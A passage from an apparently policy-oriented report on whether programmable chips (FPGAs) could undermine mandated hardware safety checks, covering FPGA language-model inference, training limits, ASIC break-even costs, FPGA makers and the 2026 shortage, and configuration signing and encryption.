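| Same | AMD V80 (FPGA), projected | about 595 | up to 190 W | 819 GB/s |
| SymbolicLight V2, integers | FPGA | 643 | about 28 W | — |
| SymbolicLight V2, 32-bit | Nvidia RTX 5090 (GPU) | 407 | about 164 W | 1,792 GB/s |

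Building such a system takes less work than it used to. Using its own library of components, the FlexLLM team got Llama-3.2-1B running with about four person-weeks of work and 600 lines of code. FeSens's *openTPU* is an AI-developed accelerator design that anyone can download and adapt for free. It runs several small language models on a Kintex-7 card.

FPGAs can also improve after they are sold. Yang and colleagues used a board from 2021 and a 4-bit number format that the Open Compute Project, an industry group, standardised in 2023. A new configuration file gave the board direct support for the format, and generation became 1.15 to 1.87 times as fast as with 16-bit weights. A regulator who assessed the board's AI performance when it went on sale would have underestimated its later performance.

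### Commercial FPGA systems

FPGA servers for inference are also sold commercially. Positron, an American company founded in 2023, sells a server called Atlas. It contains eight Altera Agilex 7 FPGAs, according to eeNews Europe's *Positron raises $23.5m for FPGA-based sustainable AI*. Peddie (2026) reports in *Positron's Asimov puts memory first* that Atlas runs in Oracle's cloud service.

According to Tom's Hardware, Positron claims that its Atlas server generates about 280 tokens per second per user on Llama 3.1 8B at 2,000 watts, compared with about 180 for an Nvidia server with eight H200 GPUs that draws roughly three times the power. Positron's *Software & Systems Overview* compares a $175,000 Atlas with a $309,000 Nvidia DGX-H100. On Llama 2 70B with eight simultaneous requests, Atlas generated 151.9 tokens per second per user and the Nvidia machine 46.8.

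These comparisons favor Positron's hardware. A GPU server is worth its price when it handles many more than eight requests at a time, because it can read each weight once and use it for all of them. Total output under a heavy load would be a fairer measure for a cloud company. Positron also attributes its advantage to memory use. VentureBeat cites the company's claim that Atlas uses 93% of its memory bandwidth, while GPUs typically use 10–30%. FlexLLM's developers measured 13% on an A100 with a very small model, but Yang and colleagues measured 70–76% on an A40 with models of 3 and 8 billion parameters, so GPUs don't always use so little of their bandwidth.

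Even if Positron's marketing exaggerates considerably, Atlas shows that programmable chips can run substantial models commercially. VentureBeat reports that one Atlas server supports models of up to 0.5 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion, so it would need six servers at the same ratio, if the software could divide the model among them. Six servers would cost about $1 million at Positron's listed price. With 16 GB boards like those Yang and colleagues used, it would take about 93 boards just to hold the weights. A company or a government could afford such hardware, but most individuals could not.

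Other companies are pursuing the same market. According to DGT Industrial's *ElastixAI Emerges From Stealth With FPGA Approach to Gen AI Supercomputing*, ElastixAI claims a cost advantage of 10 to 50 times over Nvidia's B200, depending on how fast each user's answer must arrive. In China, an Anlogic engineer told Cai that companies are linking several FPGAs, each with a large memory, into inference machines for government bodies and large firms that cannot send confidential data to a cloud service. He argued that these machines can beat expensive GPU clusters on some inference tasks, but he gave no speeds, and his employer sells the chips.

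These buyers want privacy or lower costs and have no particular reason to avoid a safety check. But their purchases fund boards, software and expertise that someone who does want to avoid one could later use.

### Why training is harder to move

Training gives FPGAs few of these advantages. A training program processes thousands of tokens together and uses each weight many times after reading it, so arithmetic capacity becomes the main constraint. He and colleagues' hardware figures show how far behind FPGAs are:

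| | AMD V80 (FPGA) | Nvidia A100 (GPU) | GPU advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 819 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | 2.4 times |
| 8-bit integer operations per second | 25 trillion | 624 trillion | 25 times |
| 16-bit floating-point operations per second | 5.3 trillion | 312 trillion | 59 times |
| Peak power | 190 W | 300 W | |

Training generally uses 16-bit arithmetic for much of the work, because a 4-bit format would round away small adjustments to the weights. Matching one A100 would therefore take about 59 V80 boards, with a combined peak power of 11.2 kilowatts, 37 times that of the GPU. The A100 dates from 2020, and current GPUs are several times faster.

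A standard estimate of the operations needed for training is 6 × parameters × training tokens. Training Llama-3.1-8B on about 15 trillion tokens therefore took about 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations. If every chip ran at its peak speed, 1,000 A100s would finish in 27 days and 1,000 V80s in 4.3 years. Real training runs are slower on either chip, and Llama-3.1-8B is a small model by current standards.

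Memory is a further difficulty. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per parameter to store the weights, the corrections to them and running averages of past corrections. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 GB, more than the 32 GB of high-bandwidth memory on a V80. Training it would mean splitting the model across several boards and exchanging results at every step, over connections much slower than those between data-centre GPUs. GPUs have software for this that has been developed over years, and FPGAs have nothing comparable.

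The FPGA projects start from models that other people trained, usually on GPUs. He and colleagues also used about 10 hours of A100 GPU time to adapt their model to the V80. Someone could train a small model or slightly modify an existing one on FPGAs, but no leading language model appears to have been trained on them.

### The price of being programmable

An FPGA needs more silicon than an ASIC for the same circuit, because it also has to provide switches, spare wires and configuration memory. Ian Kuon and Jonathan Rose compared chips of the same generation in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (2007). For circuits made only of look-up tables and flip-flops, the FPGA took 35 times the area on average, was three to four times slower, and used about 14 times the power when operating.

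Those figures are now mostly outdated because modern FPGAs include many fixed blocks for common tasks, which are nearly as efficient as the same blocks in an ASIC. Kuon and Rose had already found that built-in multipliers and memories could reduce the area gap to a factor of 18, and estimated that heavy use of them might reduce it to less than 5.

Yang and colleagues' design shows the effect in a current AI application. Each section of their circuit uses 128 built-in multipliers. When they built the multipliers from look-up tables instead, the section needed 58.8% more tables, or about 83 extra tables for each multiplier removed. They also fitted two 4-bit products into each built-in multiplier, which halved the number of multipliers they needed. Other researchers had devised an approach to save area on ASICs, but on the FPGA it needed 3.6 times as many look-up tables as Yang and colleagues'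 design.

Apex Compute, a company developing AI chips for small devices, provides a rare recent comparison of one design as an FPGA and as an ASIC. Its FPGA prototype runs at 333 MHz and is about twice as fast as an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots. The company projects that its ASIC will be 20 times as fast as the Jetson, or about ten times as fast as the prototype. The ASIC will have two processing engines instead of one and will run at 1.6 GHz, which explains almost all of the tenfold difference (2 × 1,600 / 333 = 9.6). The ASIC's clock is 4.8 times as fast, which is somewhat larger than Kuon and Rose's speed gap, but the ASIC figures are projections and the two chips may come from different manufacturing generations.

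### When a custom chip becomes cheaper

The efficiency gap makes each FPGA more expensive than an equivalent ASIC, but an ASIC has a large fixed cost for layout, masks and testing. Let D be that extra fixed cost, F the price of one FPGA and A the cost of making one ASIC. For N units, the FPGA route costs N × F and the ASIC route costs D + N × A. The two are equal when

N = D / (F − A).

For example, if the fixed cost is $2 million, the FPGA costs $20 and the ASIC costs $4, the break-even volume is $2,000,000 / ($20 − $4) = 125,000 units. A company should make the ASIC if it expects to sell more than that, and otherwise buy FPGAs.

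Someone avoiding a mandated check would usually need far fewer chips than that. For 100 machines, the FPGAs in this example cost $2,000 and the custom chips $2,000,400. FPGAs also let a small group avoid commissioning an unchecked ASIC from a chip plant, which would be expensive and would give a regulator an obvious place to intervene.

A mandate could also lead honest manufacturers to choose FPGAs. If a required check added $2 to each ASIC but did not apply to FPGAs, the break-even volume would rise to $2,000,000 / $14, or about 143,000 units. Companies planning to sell between 125,000 and 143,000 units would then save money by choosing FPGAs, and would move their products outside the rule without intending to evade it. AI design tools lower the break-even volume by reducing the fixed cost of an ASIC. If they halved that cost, the original break-even would fall to 62,500 units, although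 they cannot do much about the price of masks.

Positron is moving from FPGAs to an ASIC. It began with FPGAs because they were quick to bring to market. Co-founder Thomas Sohmers says in AIM Research's *Positron AI Claims They're Going Head to Head With Nvidia* that the company started in April 2023 and shipped its first product in August 2024. VentureBeat puts its initial funding at only $12.5 million. Positron's ASIC, called Asimov, is still in development, and Peddie says it is due in 2027. *Chipmaker Positron nabs $875M to speed up inference with consumer-grade memory* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company raised $875 million to complete the chip and bring servers based on it to production.

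Positron has not published its unit costs, but the formula gives a rough estimate. A $175,000 Atlas server works out at $21,875 per FPGA, including a share of the rest of the server. If the whole $875 million were fixed cost and each ASIC saved $21,875, Positron would break even at 40,000 chips, or 5,000 servers. The assumed fixed cost and saving are both too high, since some of the money will pay for production and the ASICs will cost money to make. These errors partly cancel out, so a break-even point in the tens of thousands of chips is plausible but only a guess.

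### Which mandates are most exposed

Substitution is the greatest threat to mandates on the controllers of expensive machines that sell in small numbers, such as DNA synthesizers. The replacement chip costs very little compared with the machine, one design works for every machine of the same model, and a single altered machine could cause serious harm. Drones are cheaper, but a $10 or $20 chip would not deter many builders, particularly since a drone's motors and sensors are standard parts.

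Programmable chips are less of a threat to mandates on running AI models. A programmable chip can run a small model at a useful speed, but so can millions of consumer GPUs sold without any check, and they are easier to use. Running the largest models would take many boards or a few servers like Atlas, which come from a small number of suppliers that a regulator could identify. The threat would grow if every new GPU carried a check and FPGA servers did not, because a company could buy an unchecked system from an ordinary vendor.

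A permit requirement for large training runs would be the hardest check to evade with FPGAs. Even with the V80, it would take dozens of boards to match one GPU from 2020, and a cluster big enough to train a leading model would be conspicuous for its electricity use and chip purchases. Legislators could leave FPGAs out of a training rule with little immediate loss. If they left FPGAs out of a rule for DNA synthesizers, its effectiveness would depend on how tightly the manufacturer had tied the rest of the machine to its original controller.

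## Who makes programmable chips

Only the company that designs a programmable chip can build a signature test into its loading circuitry. A mandate would therefore depend on how many such companies there are and which governments can regulate them. A few American companies earn most of the industry's revenue, but about a dozen companies in the United States, Europe, Japan and China make chips small and cheap enough to replace a machine's controller.

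The whole market is small. Kidd, Lee and Schneier (2025), in *Securing a Silicon Pathway*, a report for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, put it at about $10 billion a year, roughly 1.4% of the $697 billion in total semiconductor sales that the chip industry's statistics body had forecast for 2025. China's *Securities Times*, in *“万能芯片”FPGA交货周期延长 国产替代加快步伐* (2026), cites a market-research estimate of $11.73 billion for 2025, rising to $19.34 billion in 2030.

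### The American suppliers

AMD is the largest supplier. In 2022 it bought Xilinx, which had sold the first commercial FPGA in 1985. AMD does not publish its revenue from FPGAs alone. Its embedded segment, which combines most of the former Xilinx business with some ordinary processors, took in about $3.5 billion in 2025.

Altera comes second. Intel bought it in 2015 for $16.7 billion. In September 2025, Intel sold 51% to the private-equity firm Silver Lake at a price that valued the whole company at $8.75 billion, and kept the other 49%. Altera's revenue in 2024, its last full year under Intel's control, was $1.54 billion.

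The *Securities Times* reports that the two companies hold more than 70% of the world market, which is hard to reconcile with their accounts. Their combined revenue was about $5 billion, or 43% of a market of $11.73 billion. AMD books some data-centre FPGAs in another segment, which may explain part of the difference. The two companies clearly lead, but a regulator should not rely on the exact share.

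The other American suppliers are much smaller. Lattice Semiconductor (2026) reported revenue of $523.3 million for 2025, mostly from small, low-power chips. Microchip, a large maker of microcontrollers, gained its FPGA business by buying Microsemi in 2018 and does not report FPGA sales separately. Achronix and Efinix are privately owned and publish no accounts. QuickLogic, which is publicly traded, had revenue of only about $20 million in 2024, and its EOS S3 chip has fewer than 1,000 logic cells.

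A logic cell is nominally one look-up table and one flip-flop, but companies count cells differently, so comparisons between makers are rough. AMD's largest chip, the VP1902, has about 8.5 million six-input tables. AMD multiplies that number by roughly 2.2, because a six-input table can do more than a four-input one, and advertises 18.5 million cells. Many of the figures below for AMD, Altera and the Chinese companies come from *国产FPGA，机会来了* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology-news site TMTPost.

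| Company | Ownership | Process and foundry of a recent family | Largest chip, in logic cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Listed, US | 7 nm, TSMC | 18.5 million |
| Altera | Silver Lake 51%, Intel 49% | Intel 7, Intel | 10.2 million (an older family) |
| Achronix | Private, US | 7 nm, TSMC | about 0.7 million six-input tables |
| Lattice | Listed, US | 16 nm, TSMC | about 0.6 million |
| Microchip | Listed, US | 28 nm, UMC | about 0.5 million |
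| Efinix | Private, US | 16 nm, TSMC | about 0.4 million |
| Fudan Microelectronics | Listed, with state-affiliated shareholders | Between 10 and 20 nm | 4 million |
| Pango | Private, with state-backed investors | FinFET | 1.3 million |
| Anlogic | Listed, with state investors | FinFET | — |
| Gowin | Private, with a state-backed fund as largest shareholder | 22 nm, TSMC | about 0.14 million |

The nanometre figure refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations. FinFET is a type of transistor that most chip plants adopted at about 16 nm. TSMC and UMC are Taiwanese foundries, which make chips that other companies design.

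Supply is most concentrated in high-end FPGAs. TMTPost first reports that AMD, Altera and Lattice hold more than 90% of the high-end market, and later that AMD and Altera alone hold that share. The second claim is more plausible, since Lattice describes its business as small and mid-range FPGAs.

American control of design does not extend to manufacturing. Kidd, Lee and Schneier (2025) emphasise in *The journey of reprogrammable semiconductors through their supply chain* that American companies depend on East Asian foundries, especially TSMC, and on Chinese plants for assembly, testing and packaging. Altera is a partial exception because Intel makes many of its chips.

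### The Chinese suppliers and their funding

*Reprogramming the future* (Lee, Kidd and Schneier, 2025) profiles five Chinese companies that sell low-end and mid-range FPGAs, all with some government-linked backing. Anlogic received money in 2019 from the national semiconductor fund, called the Big Fund. Gowin's largest shareholder is a state-backed fund from Guangzhou, which led an investment round of 880 million yuan (about $125 million) in 2022. Fudan Microelectronics grew out of Fudan University and has state-affiliated shareholders and large government research grants. Pango, Huawei's main FPGA supplier, has government-backed investors. Hercules Microelectronics, founded in 2017, raised money from funds linked to Beijing's city government.

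The Big Fund's three phases total an estimated $97 billion for the whole Chinese chip industry, and Lee and colleagues do not give a total for FPGAs. They also argue that Anlogic has struggled to stay profitable without continued state support. The company made a profit of $8.9 million in 2022, then lost about $28 million in each of the next two years, while the Big Fund cut its holding from roughly 39 million shares to 31 million. The timing is weak evidence for this, because demand fell across the industry. Revenue at Lattice, which had no such fund behind it, fell by about 30% between 2023 and 2024.

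Lee and colleagues call Anlogic the largest Chinese FPGA vendor. Their source is an article about its 2021 stock-market listing, and the accompanying figure for its share of the low-end market is from 2019. More recent accounts suggest that Fudan is larger. According to Cai, Fudan's sales of "FPGA and other products" came to about 740 million yuan in the first half of 2026, while Anlogic forecast total revenue of 410 to 450 million. Because Fudan's figure includes other products, its lead in FPGAs is not certain. Pango may also be larger than Anlogic, but its sales are hard to isolate. Unigroup Guoxin, a major shareholder in Pango, reported group revenue of 3.44 billion yuan for the same period, much of it from other kinds of chip.

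These companies are improving but are still small by American standards. Anlogic's 2025 revenue was 520 million yuan, about a seventh of Lattice's. TMTPost calls Pango's Titan-3, which has up to 1.3 million logic cells, the most advanced Chinese-designed FPGA in mass production. TMTPost also lists Fudan chips with up to 4 million. If both statements are true, Fudan's largest chips are not yet in volume production. One commentator told the *Securities Times* that high-end Chinese chips still lag in manufacturing process, design software and support for particular industries.

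### The blocked sale of Lattice

The American government treated small programmable chips as strategically important well before anyone proposed mandatory checks. In November 2016 Lattice agreed to sell itself for $1.3 billion to Canyon Bridge, an investment firm with money from the Chinese state. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, opposed the deal, and President Trump blocked it in September 2017. The Treasury cited the possible transfer of intellectual property, the Chinese government's role, and the American government's own use of Lattice products.

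The decision kept Lattice, with its designs and engineers, under American ownership. Washington could now impose a load-time test on Lattice directly, which would be much harder with a Chinese-owned company that could move its design work abroad. But the decision did not keep China out of the small-chip market, since the Chinese company Gowin was already three years old in 2017.

### The 2026 shortage

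In July 2026 the *Securities Times* reported that imported FPGAs generally took about 52 weeks to reach Chinese buyers, up from 8 to 12 weeks. It cited supply-chain contacts and a chip distributor. Cai gave the same figures three weeks later, possibly repeating them rather than confirming them independently.

The distributor also said prices had risen on the spot market, where traders sell chips from stock. Since the start of the year, one imported model with a part number beginning "XC", Xilinx's usual prefix, had gone from 220 yuan to 850, and another beginning "EP", which Altera uses, had gone from 120 yuan to 1,200. He called this a seven- to tenfold increase, although the first chip's price had not quite quadrupled. Buyers who ordered from the manufacturer paid much less but had to wait.

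Among the vendors, Lattice has confirmed the shortage but not the 52-week figure. In November 2025, its finance chief described extended lead times as manageable, according to StockStory (2025). On its August 2026 call with investors, Lattice Semiconductor (2026) reported a backlog of orders extending well into 2027. StockStory's *Lattice Semiconductor's Q2 Earnings Call* (2026) adds that the company's chief executive acknowledged industry-wide bottlenecks in assembly, expected new capacity agreements to resolve them by the end of the year, and planned to pass some of the higher costs on to customers. Neither AMD nor Altera appears to have published a lead time.

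Other reports point to a real shortage of FPGAs and other chips. *Chip test equipment makers hit by FPGA, CPU supply crunch* (Wang, 2026) cites a South Korean report that makers of chip-testing equipment were waiting much longer for FPGAs, processors and other parts. *Chip lead times extend as cloud AI squeezes capacity* (Liu, 2026) quotes a distributor who said the wait for STMicroelectronics microcontrollers was also 52 weeks.

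AI data centres are a large part of the cause. An Anlogic engineer told Cai that a server often needs several low-end or mid-range FPGAs to add connections and move data, whatever chip runs the AI model. Lattice sells many chips for this purpose. Its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $291 million, up 118% on the year before, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Lattice Semiconductor Blows Past Q3 2026 Estimates on AI Demand* (2026). That includes about two months of sales from AMI, a firmware company that Lattice had just acquired. Lattice had forecast that AMI would contribute $33 to $37 million, according to Burke's *Lattice Semiconductor Q2 FY 2026* (2026). If AMI met that forecast, Lattice's chip revenue still rose by over 90%, partly because of higher prices.

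Another explanation, from TMTPost, is that Xilinx moved 70–80% of its advanced manufacturing capacity to AI-related FPGAs in 2025 and cut back on cheaper ones. The article gives no source for this, and it mistakenly credits Xilinx with price increases of 10–20% on the Stratix, Arria and Agilex families, which are Altera products. The distributor in the *Securities Times* made a similar but less specific claim, that foreign makers were putting data-centre chips first and high-end FPGAs second.

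Chinese makers gained orders as a result, though it is hard to say how many. The distributor had found Chinese replacements for more than 50 customers' designs in about three months. Anlogic told the *Securities Times* that the shortage was speeding up the switch to domestic suppliers, but did not list the shortage among the main reasons for its own revenue growth. The Chinese chips are often not fully pin-compatible and may need different voltages or surrounding parts, so replacement takes some engineering, and a manufacturer that has done that work has little reason to switch back.

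In 2025, Lee and colleagues expected new Chinese factories to produce so many cheap chips that American FPGA companies might be priced out of important parts of the market. Over the following year, prices instead rose and Lattice set revenue records. The forecast could still come true when the new factories open and demand cools, but American makers are now losing low-end customers because they cannot supply chips fast enough.

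A mandate could also push some honest manufacturers to Chinese chips if it made American ones slower to obtain or more awkward to use. The shortage suggests they could switch within months. High prices would not stop someone who wanted to avoid a check, since even at 1,200 yuan, the more expensive chip cost only about $170.

### Programmable logic inside other chips

Some companies license programmable logic for use inside other chips, and a list of FPGA makers leaves them out. The buyer receives a design for a block of look-up tables and wiring and places it on its own chip beside fixed circuits. Achronix, QuickLogic and the French company Menta sell such designs. Analog Devices, a large American chipmaker, bought another licensor, Flex Logix, in 2024.

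The finished product may be sold as a network chip or a processor, a name that doesn't suggest part of its circuit can change. The licensor does not make the chip and may not know which machines will use it. A rule that applied only to chips sold as FPGAs or CPLDs would not cover it. A better rule would apply to any chip with circuitry that a loaded file can alter, and would make the company that sells the finished chip responsible.

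That wording would cover some very small devices. Several of Microchip's microcontrollers include a few configurable logic cells, each of which can act as a four-input AND gate. One cell could hold the motor rule, which would make these microcontrollers programmable chips in a minor sense. Legislators would probably need to set a minimum size, but a threshold low enough to cover every useful controller would also cover many harmless parts.

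### What a rule could reach

The supply of advanced AI chips is a chokepoint because very few companies can design or make them. The supply of high-end FPGAs is nearly as concentrated. Most of the systems described earlier for running language models use AMD or Altera chips. An American rule could cover nearly all such hardware today. Chinese makers are catching up in logic cells, but running a language model depends more on memory bandwidth, for which TMTPost gives no figure.

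A machine's controller needs far fewer look-up tables than the VP1902 has. The small SERV processor, for example, would use less than 1/40,000 of them. Chips with a few thousand tables do not need advanced manufacturing, and Anlogic still sells FPGAs made on a 55 nm process. The chokepoint argument therefore fails for DNA synthesizers and drones.

A rule that applied only to American companies would cover most of the world's FPGA sales by value, but someone who wants to replace one controller needs only one chip, from any supplier. The rule would not cover Gowin and Anlogic, or Cologne Chip in Germany, NanoXplore in France and Renesas in Japan, which all sell FPGAs. Congress could instead regulate every chip sold in the United States, wherever its maker was based. Large importers would probably comply, but customs officers would struggle to find a $10 chip in a parcel or inside a finished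 machine.

A chipmaker's nationality can also be unclear. Efinix has its headquarters in California, but the *Securities Times* and TMTPost both count Yilingsi, the company behind Efinix's products in China, as a domestic Chinese maker. The product line that TMTPost mentions has the same name as Efinix's Titanium family. Legislators would have to decide whether a rule for Efinix also covered chips that a Chinese affiliate sold in China.

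If American allies joined, the rule would cover the European and Japanese makers and, more importantly, the Taiwanese and South Korean foundries. Taiwan could forbid TSMC and UMC from making programmable chips without the test, which would affect Gowin as well as AMD. The effect on Chinese makers might not last. Anlogic already ships an FPGA made on a Chinese 28 nm process, and TMTPost reports that most Chinese FPGAs come from foundries in China or otherwise under the makers' control. Pressure on foreign foundries would slow China's high-end chips, which need newer processes, more than its low-end ones.

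Only a rule that included China would reach nearly all new production. The Chinese government could enforce such a rule, because it or its funds have stakes in most of the main Chinese suppliers. But it has spent a decade trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips, and would be unlikely to accept a test if Americans held the signing keys. The United States would be just as reluctant to let Chinese officials decide which circuits its machines could run. Each country could sign files for its own market, but then a chip bought in one country might accept circuits that the other prohibits.

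### Chips that outlast the rule

Even a worldwide rule would not affect chips already sold. An industry source told Kidd and colleagues that a single FPGA model often stays in production for more than 20 years. AMD launched its 7-series in 2010 and has committed to supplying it until at least 2035. If a mandate applied only to new designs, makers could legally keep selling these older models for decades. To cover them, the mandate would have to apply to every chip made after a certain date, and makers would have to redesign the loading circuitry of models that customers chose because they do not change.

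The chips in use would then be replaced slowly. If each chip stayed in service for 20 years and the industry sold the same number every year, 15 of the 20 years' worth of chips in use, or 75%, would still lack the test five years after the mandate took effect. If sales grew by 10% a year, close to the growth rate in the market forecast, that share would be about 55%, because more of the chips in use would be new. Service lives vary a great deal, so these figures give only a rough idea of how slow the change would be.

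Resale would keep many of the old chips available. Kidd and colleagues point out that customers can easily move an FPGA from one application to another. An SRAM-based chip taken from a scrapped telephone base station can take a new circuit unless its previous owner permanently locked it, whereas an ASIC from the same equipment would be useless for most other purposes. The spot market that supplied Chinese factories in 2026 already moves chips between strangers, and a mandate would make untested ones more valuable. A government could buy them back or require dealers to register sales, but one small chip is enough to run a machine, and millions are already in warehouses, workshops and old equipment.

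## Encrypting and signing the configuration

Many FPGAs can already reject a configuration file that lacks a valid signature, so a mandate could build on existing circuitry. But vendors designed this feature to protect a chip's owner from thieves and saboteurs. The owner sets the key and can therefore sign any circuit, including one that omits a mandated check. A mandate would have to give control of the key to someone else, which would affect how companies make, test, update and resell the chips.

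### Hiding a design and deciding what may load

Encryption scrambles the configuration file so that a competitor who copies it from a machine cannot read the design. Configuration authentication checks whether the file comes from the holder of a particular key and whether anyone has altered it. Chips with both features often use a separate key for each (Altera, *Security Overview for SDM-Based FPGA Devices*, 2025).

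Only authentication helps enforce a mandatory safety check. If the owner encrypts the motor rule, outsiders cannot tell whether the lookup table holds 0x8000 or 0x8080, but the chip will load either value. Encryption can also hinder inspection, because an inspector who copies the file needs the owner's key to read it.

Authentication can use a shared secret key or a public-key signature. AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts and authenticates at once, uses the same secret key to protect the file and to check it, so the chip has to hold that key. With a public-key signature, such as RSA, the owner signs the file with a private key and the chip checks the signature with a public one. The public key cannot produce signatures, so it does no harm if someone reads it.

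### A secure start-up, step by step

Xilinx (2023), now part of AMD, describes the process for its UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips in *Using Encryption and Authentication to Secure an UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Bitstream*. Before the machine ships, the owner creates a pair of RSA keys and a 256-bit AES key to keep the design secret. The AES key enters the chip through JTAG, a standard port for testing and programming. Nobody can read it back, and the chip reports only whether a checksum of the stored key is correct. The owner also writes a 384-bit hash (a short fingerprint) of the public key into fuses, and can blow another fuse to make the signature test compulsory.

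At each start, the chip then goes through these steps:

1. It reads the file into its own memory, along with the public key and signature that accompany it.
2. It compares the public key with the hash in its fuses.
3. It uses the public key and the signature to work out what the file's hash should be, calculates the actual hash and compares the two.
4. If they match, it decrypts the file, provided the owner encrypted it.
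5. It sets the look-up tables and wiring, and the circuit starts.

Changing one bit of a signed configuration file makes the signature check fail. For example, if someone edited a motor rule from 0x8000 to 0x8080, the chip would reject the file.

After a failure, the chip clears its configuration and loads a backup file if the owner has enabled one. Otherwise it shuts its configuration interface until someone resets the chip or turns the power off and on.

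The signature test can make loading take up to three times as long. UltraScale chips also cannot combine it with compressed files, partial reconfiguration or loading over PCI Express, the usual connection between a computer and its expansion cards. A mandate that relied on this test would take those features away from anyone using these chips.

Altera's recent FPGAs use a small dedicated processor, the Secure Device Manager, for the same work. It starts from permanent memory, verifies firmware that Altera has signed, and then uses that firmware to check the owner's file. According to Frost's *Security*, an Altera technology brief, the processor can also monitor the chip's clocks, voltage and temperature. If the readings suggest tampering, the chip can lock itself and erase its configuration or its encryption key. This is close to the tamper response that Tegmark and Omohundro want, although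 it covers only some of the sensors on their list.

### Where the chip keeps its keys

The hash of the owner's public key goes into fuses on both companies' chips. Owners have more choice about the secret encryption key:

| Storage | How it works | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuses | A strong current permanently alters tiny links in the chip | Needs no battery | The owner can never change or erase the key |
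| Battery-backed memory | A small battery preserves the key when the power is off | The owner can replace the key, and the chip can erase it | The battery may not last, especially in heat |
| Physical variation | The chip derives a value from its own manufacturing differences and encrypts the key with it | The encrypted key is useless on any other chip | Needs an extra set-up step and, on some chips, a separate licence |

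The last option uses a circuit called a physically unclonable function (PUF). Chips made from the same masks differ slightly, and the circuit turns those differences into a number unique to each chip. On Altera's Stratix 10, the encrypted key then sits in ordinary flash memory beside the FPGA.

Xilinx considers fuses less secure than battery-backed memory because nobody can erase a key from them in an emergency. On UltraScale chips, battery-backed memory also has a counter that erases the key when it reaches zero. The owner can set it to count failed attempts or every start. Counting every start limits the chip to a fixed number of starts, which resembles the GPU in *Provably safe systems* that stops working without fresh tokens. However, the owner can write the key again when the counter runs out, so a regulator would need a version that only the regulator could reset.

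Owners often hire another company to assemble their machines and may not trust it with the key. Xilinx lets them hand over a version encrypted with a "family key" that is the same in every UltraScale chip. Xilinx gives the family key only to qualified customers who ask for it.

### Debug ports and old files

A signature check is of little use if someone can bypass it through a test port. The Stratix 10 security guide from Intel (2023), which owned Altera at the time, lists a fuse that disables JTAG. It also describes a less drastic option, in which the chip opens its debugging functions only to someone with a signed authorisation. AMD's UltraScale chips have a fuse that blocks the manufacturer's own test access, but Xilinx recommends against using it.

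Old files are a different problem, because their signatures remain valid after the owner finds a fault in the design. On the Stratix 10, the owner's root key does not usually sign designs directly. It authorises another key, which can authorise a further one, up to three. Each of these keys has a set of permissions and a cancellation number. To retire an old design, the owner signs the new version with a different key and blows the fuse that cancels the old key's number. The chip then rejects every file the old key signed.

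AMD offers key revocation on its Zynq UltraScale+ chips, according to Xilinx's *Use Secure Boot Features to Protect Your Design*. The procedure for plain UltraScale FPGAs stores one public-key hash and includes no way to revoke it, so old and new files signed with the same key both pass the signature check.

### What the vendors offer

Every commercial FPGA vendor has some families with built-in authentication, according to the US National Security Agency (NSA), which advises the American military on chip security. The statement comes from the NSA's *DoD Microelectronics* (2024), a set of recommended practices. The word "some" is important, since many of the smallest and cheapest chips lack the feature:

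| Chips | Encryption | Authentication of the owner's file | Is it optional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD 7-series | Yes, except the two smallest Spartan-7 chips | Shared secret | Yes |
| AMD UltraScale and UltraScale+ | Yes | Shared secret or RSA signature | Yes |
| Altera Cyclone V | Yes | No signature test | Yes |
| Altera Stratix 10 and Agilex | Yes | Elliptic-curve signature | Yes |
| Lattice iCE40 | No | No | — |
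| Lattice ECP5 | Yes | No signature test | Yes |
| Lattice Nexus | Yes | Elliptic-curve signature | Yes |
| Microchip PolarFire | Yes | Shared secret | No |
| Gowin Arora | Yes | Apparently no signature test | Yes |

Elliptic-curve signatures serve the same purpose as RSA signatures but use shorter keys. CPLDs typically offer even less protection than small FPGAs, often just a setting that prevents people from copying the stored configuration.

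Microchip's PolarFire FPGAs are unusual because they require every configuration file to be encrypted and authenticated. But Microchip's software supplies a default key for owners who have not set their own, so anyone with the software can still load a design. Compulsory authentication therefore doesn't help enforce mandatory safety checks unless someone also restricts who can sign designs.

On most other chips, the features are off by default. AMD's Vivado encrypts or signs a file only if the designer tells it to. Agilex chips always authenticate Altera's firmware, but authenticating the owner's file is optional, as Intel's *Security Considerations* explains. Some features also depend on the part number. All Stratix 10 chips support authentication, but only those with part numbers ending in "AS" have the advanced security features.

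Owners have practical reasons to leave these features off. If an owner makes the signature test compulsory on an UltraScale chip and then loses the private key, the chip can never load a new file. Xilinx also refuses returns of faulty chips on which the test is compulsory, because it cannot load its own test files onto them. Kidd and colleagues found that most FPGA companies underinvest in security, although one of their industry sources said it was easier to attack a chip through its configuration than by getting into TSMC.

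Every chip in the Agilex 3 family, Altera's small, inexpensive line, now supports authentication, according to the *Device Configuration User Guide Agilex 3 FPGAs and SoCs* (2025). Chipmakers could therefore use existing technology to meet a rule requiring a signature test in new chips. The rule would mainly affect products like the iCE40, whose makers have left the test out to save space, power and money.

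### Signatures that survive quantum computers

RSA and elliptic-curve signatures depend on mathematical problems that a large enough quantum computer could solve. Anyone with such a computer could work out a private key from the public one and sign any file. Newer "post-quantum" signatures depend on problems that no known quantum method can solve quickly.

Altera (2026) announced in September that Agilex 3 and Agilex 5 chips with post-quantum secure start-up were shipping. Electronic Design's *Post-Quantum Crypto Secures FPGA Boot* (2025) had already covered the feature in the Agilex 5 D-Series. Only selected versions of the two families have the feature, and the larger Agilex 7 and 9 lack it, according to Altera's *Addressing PQC and CRA with Crypto-Agile Security in Agilex Devices*. AMD and Lattice also advertise post-quantum security on some recent chips, including AMD's Spartan UltraScale+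 and Lattice's MachXO5-NX TDQ.

An owner who worries about quantum computers can buy newer chips for the next product, but a regulator would have to choose a signature method that stays secure for as long as the chips remain in use, which may be decades. Altera can update the firmware that checks the owner's file, but not the permanent memory that checks the firmware. A new mandate that relied on RSA or elliptic curves alone would therefore make little sense.

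### Failures and official guidance

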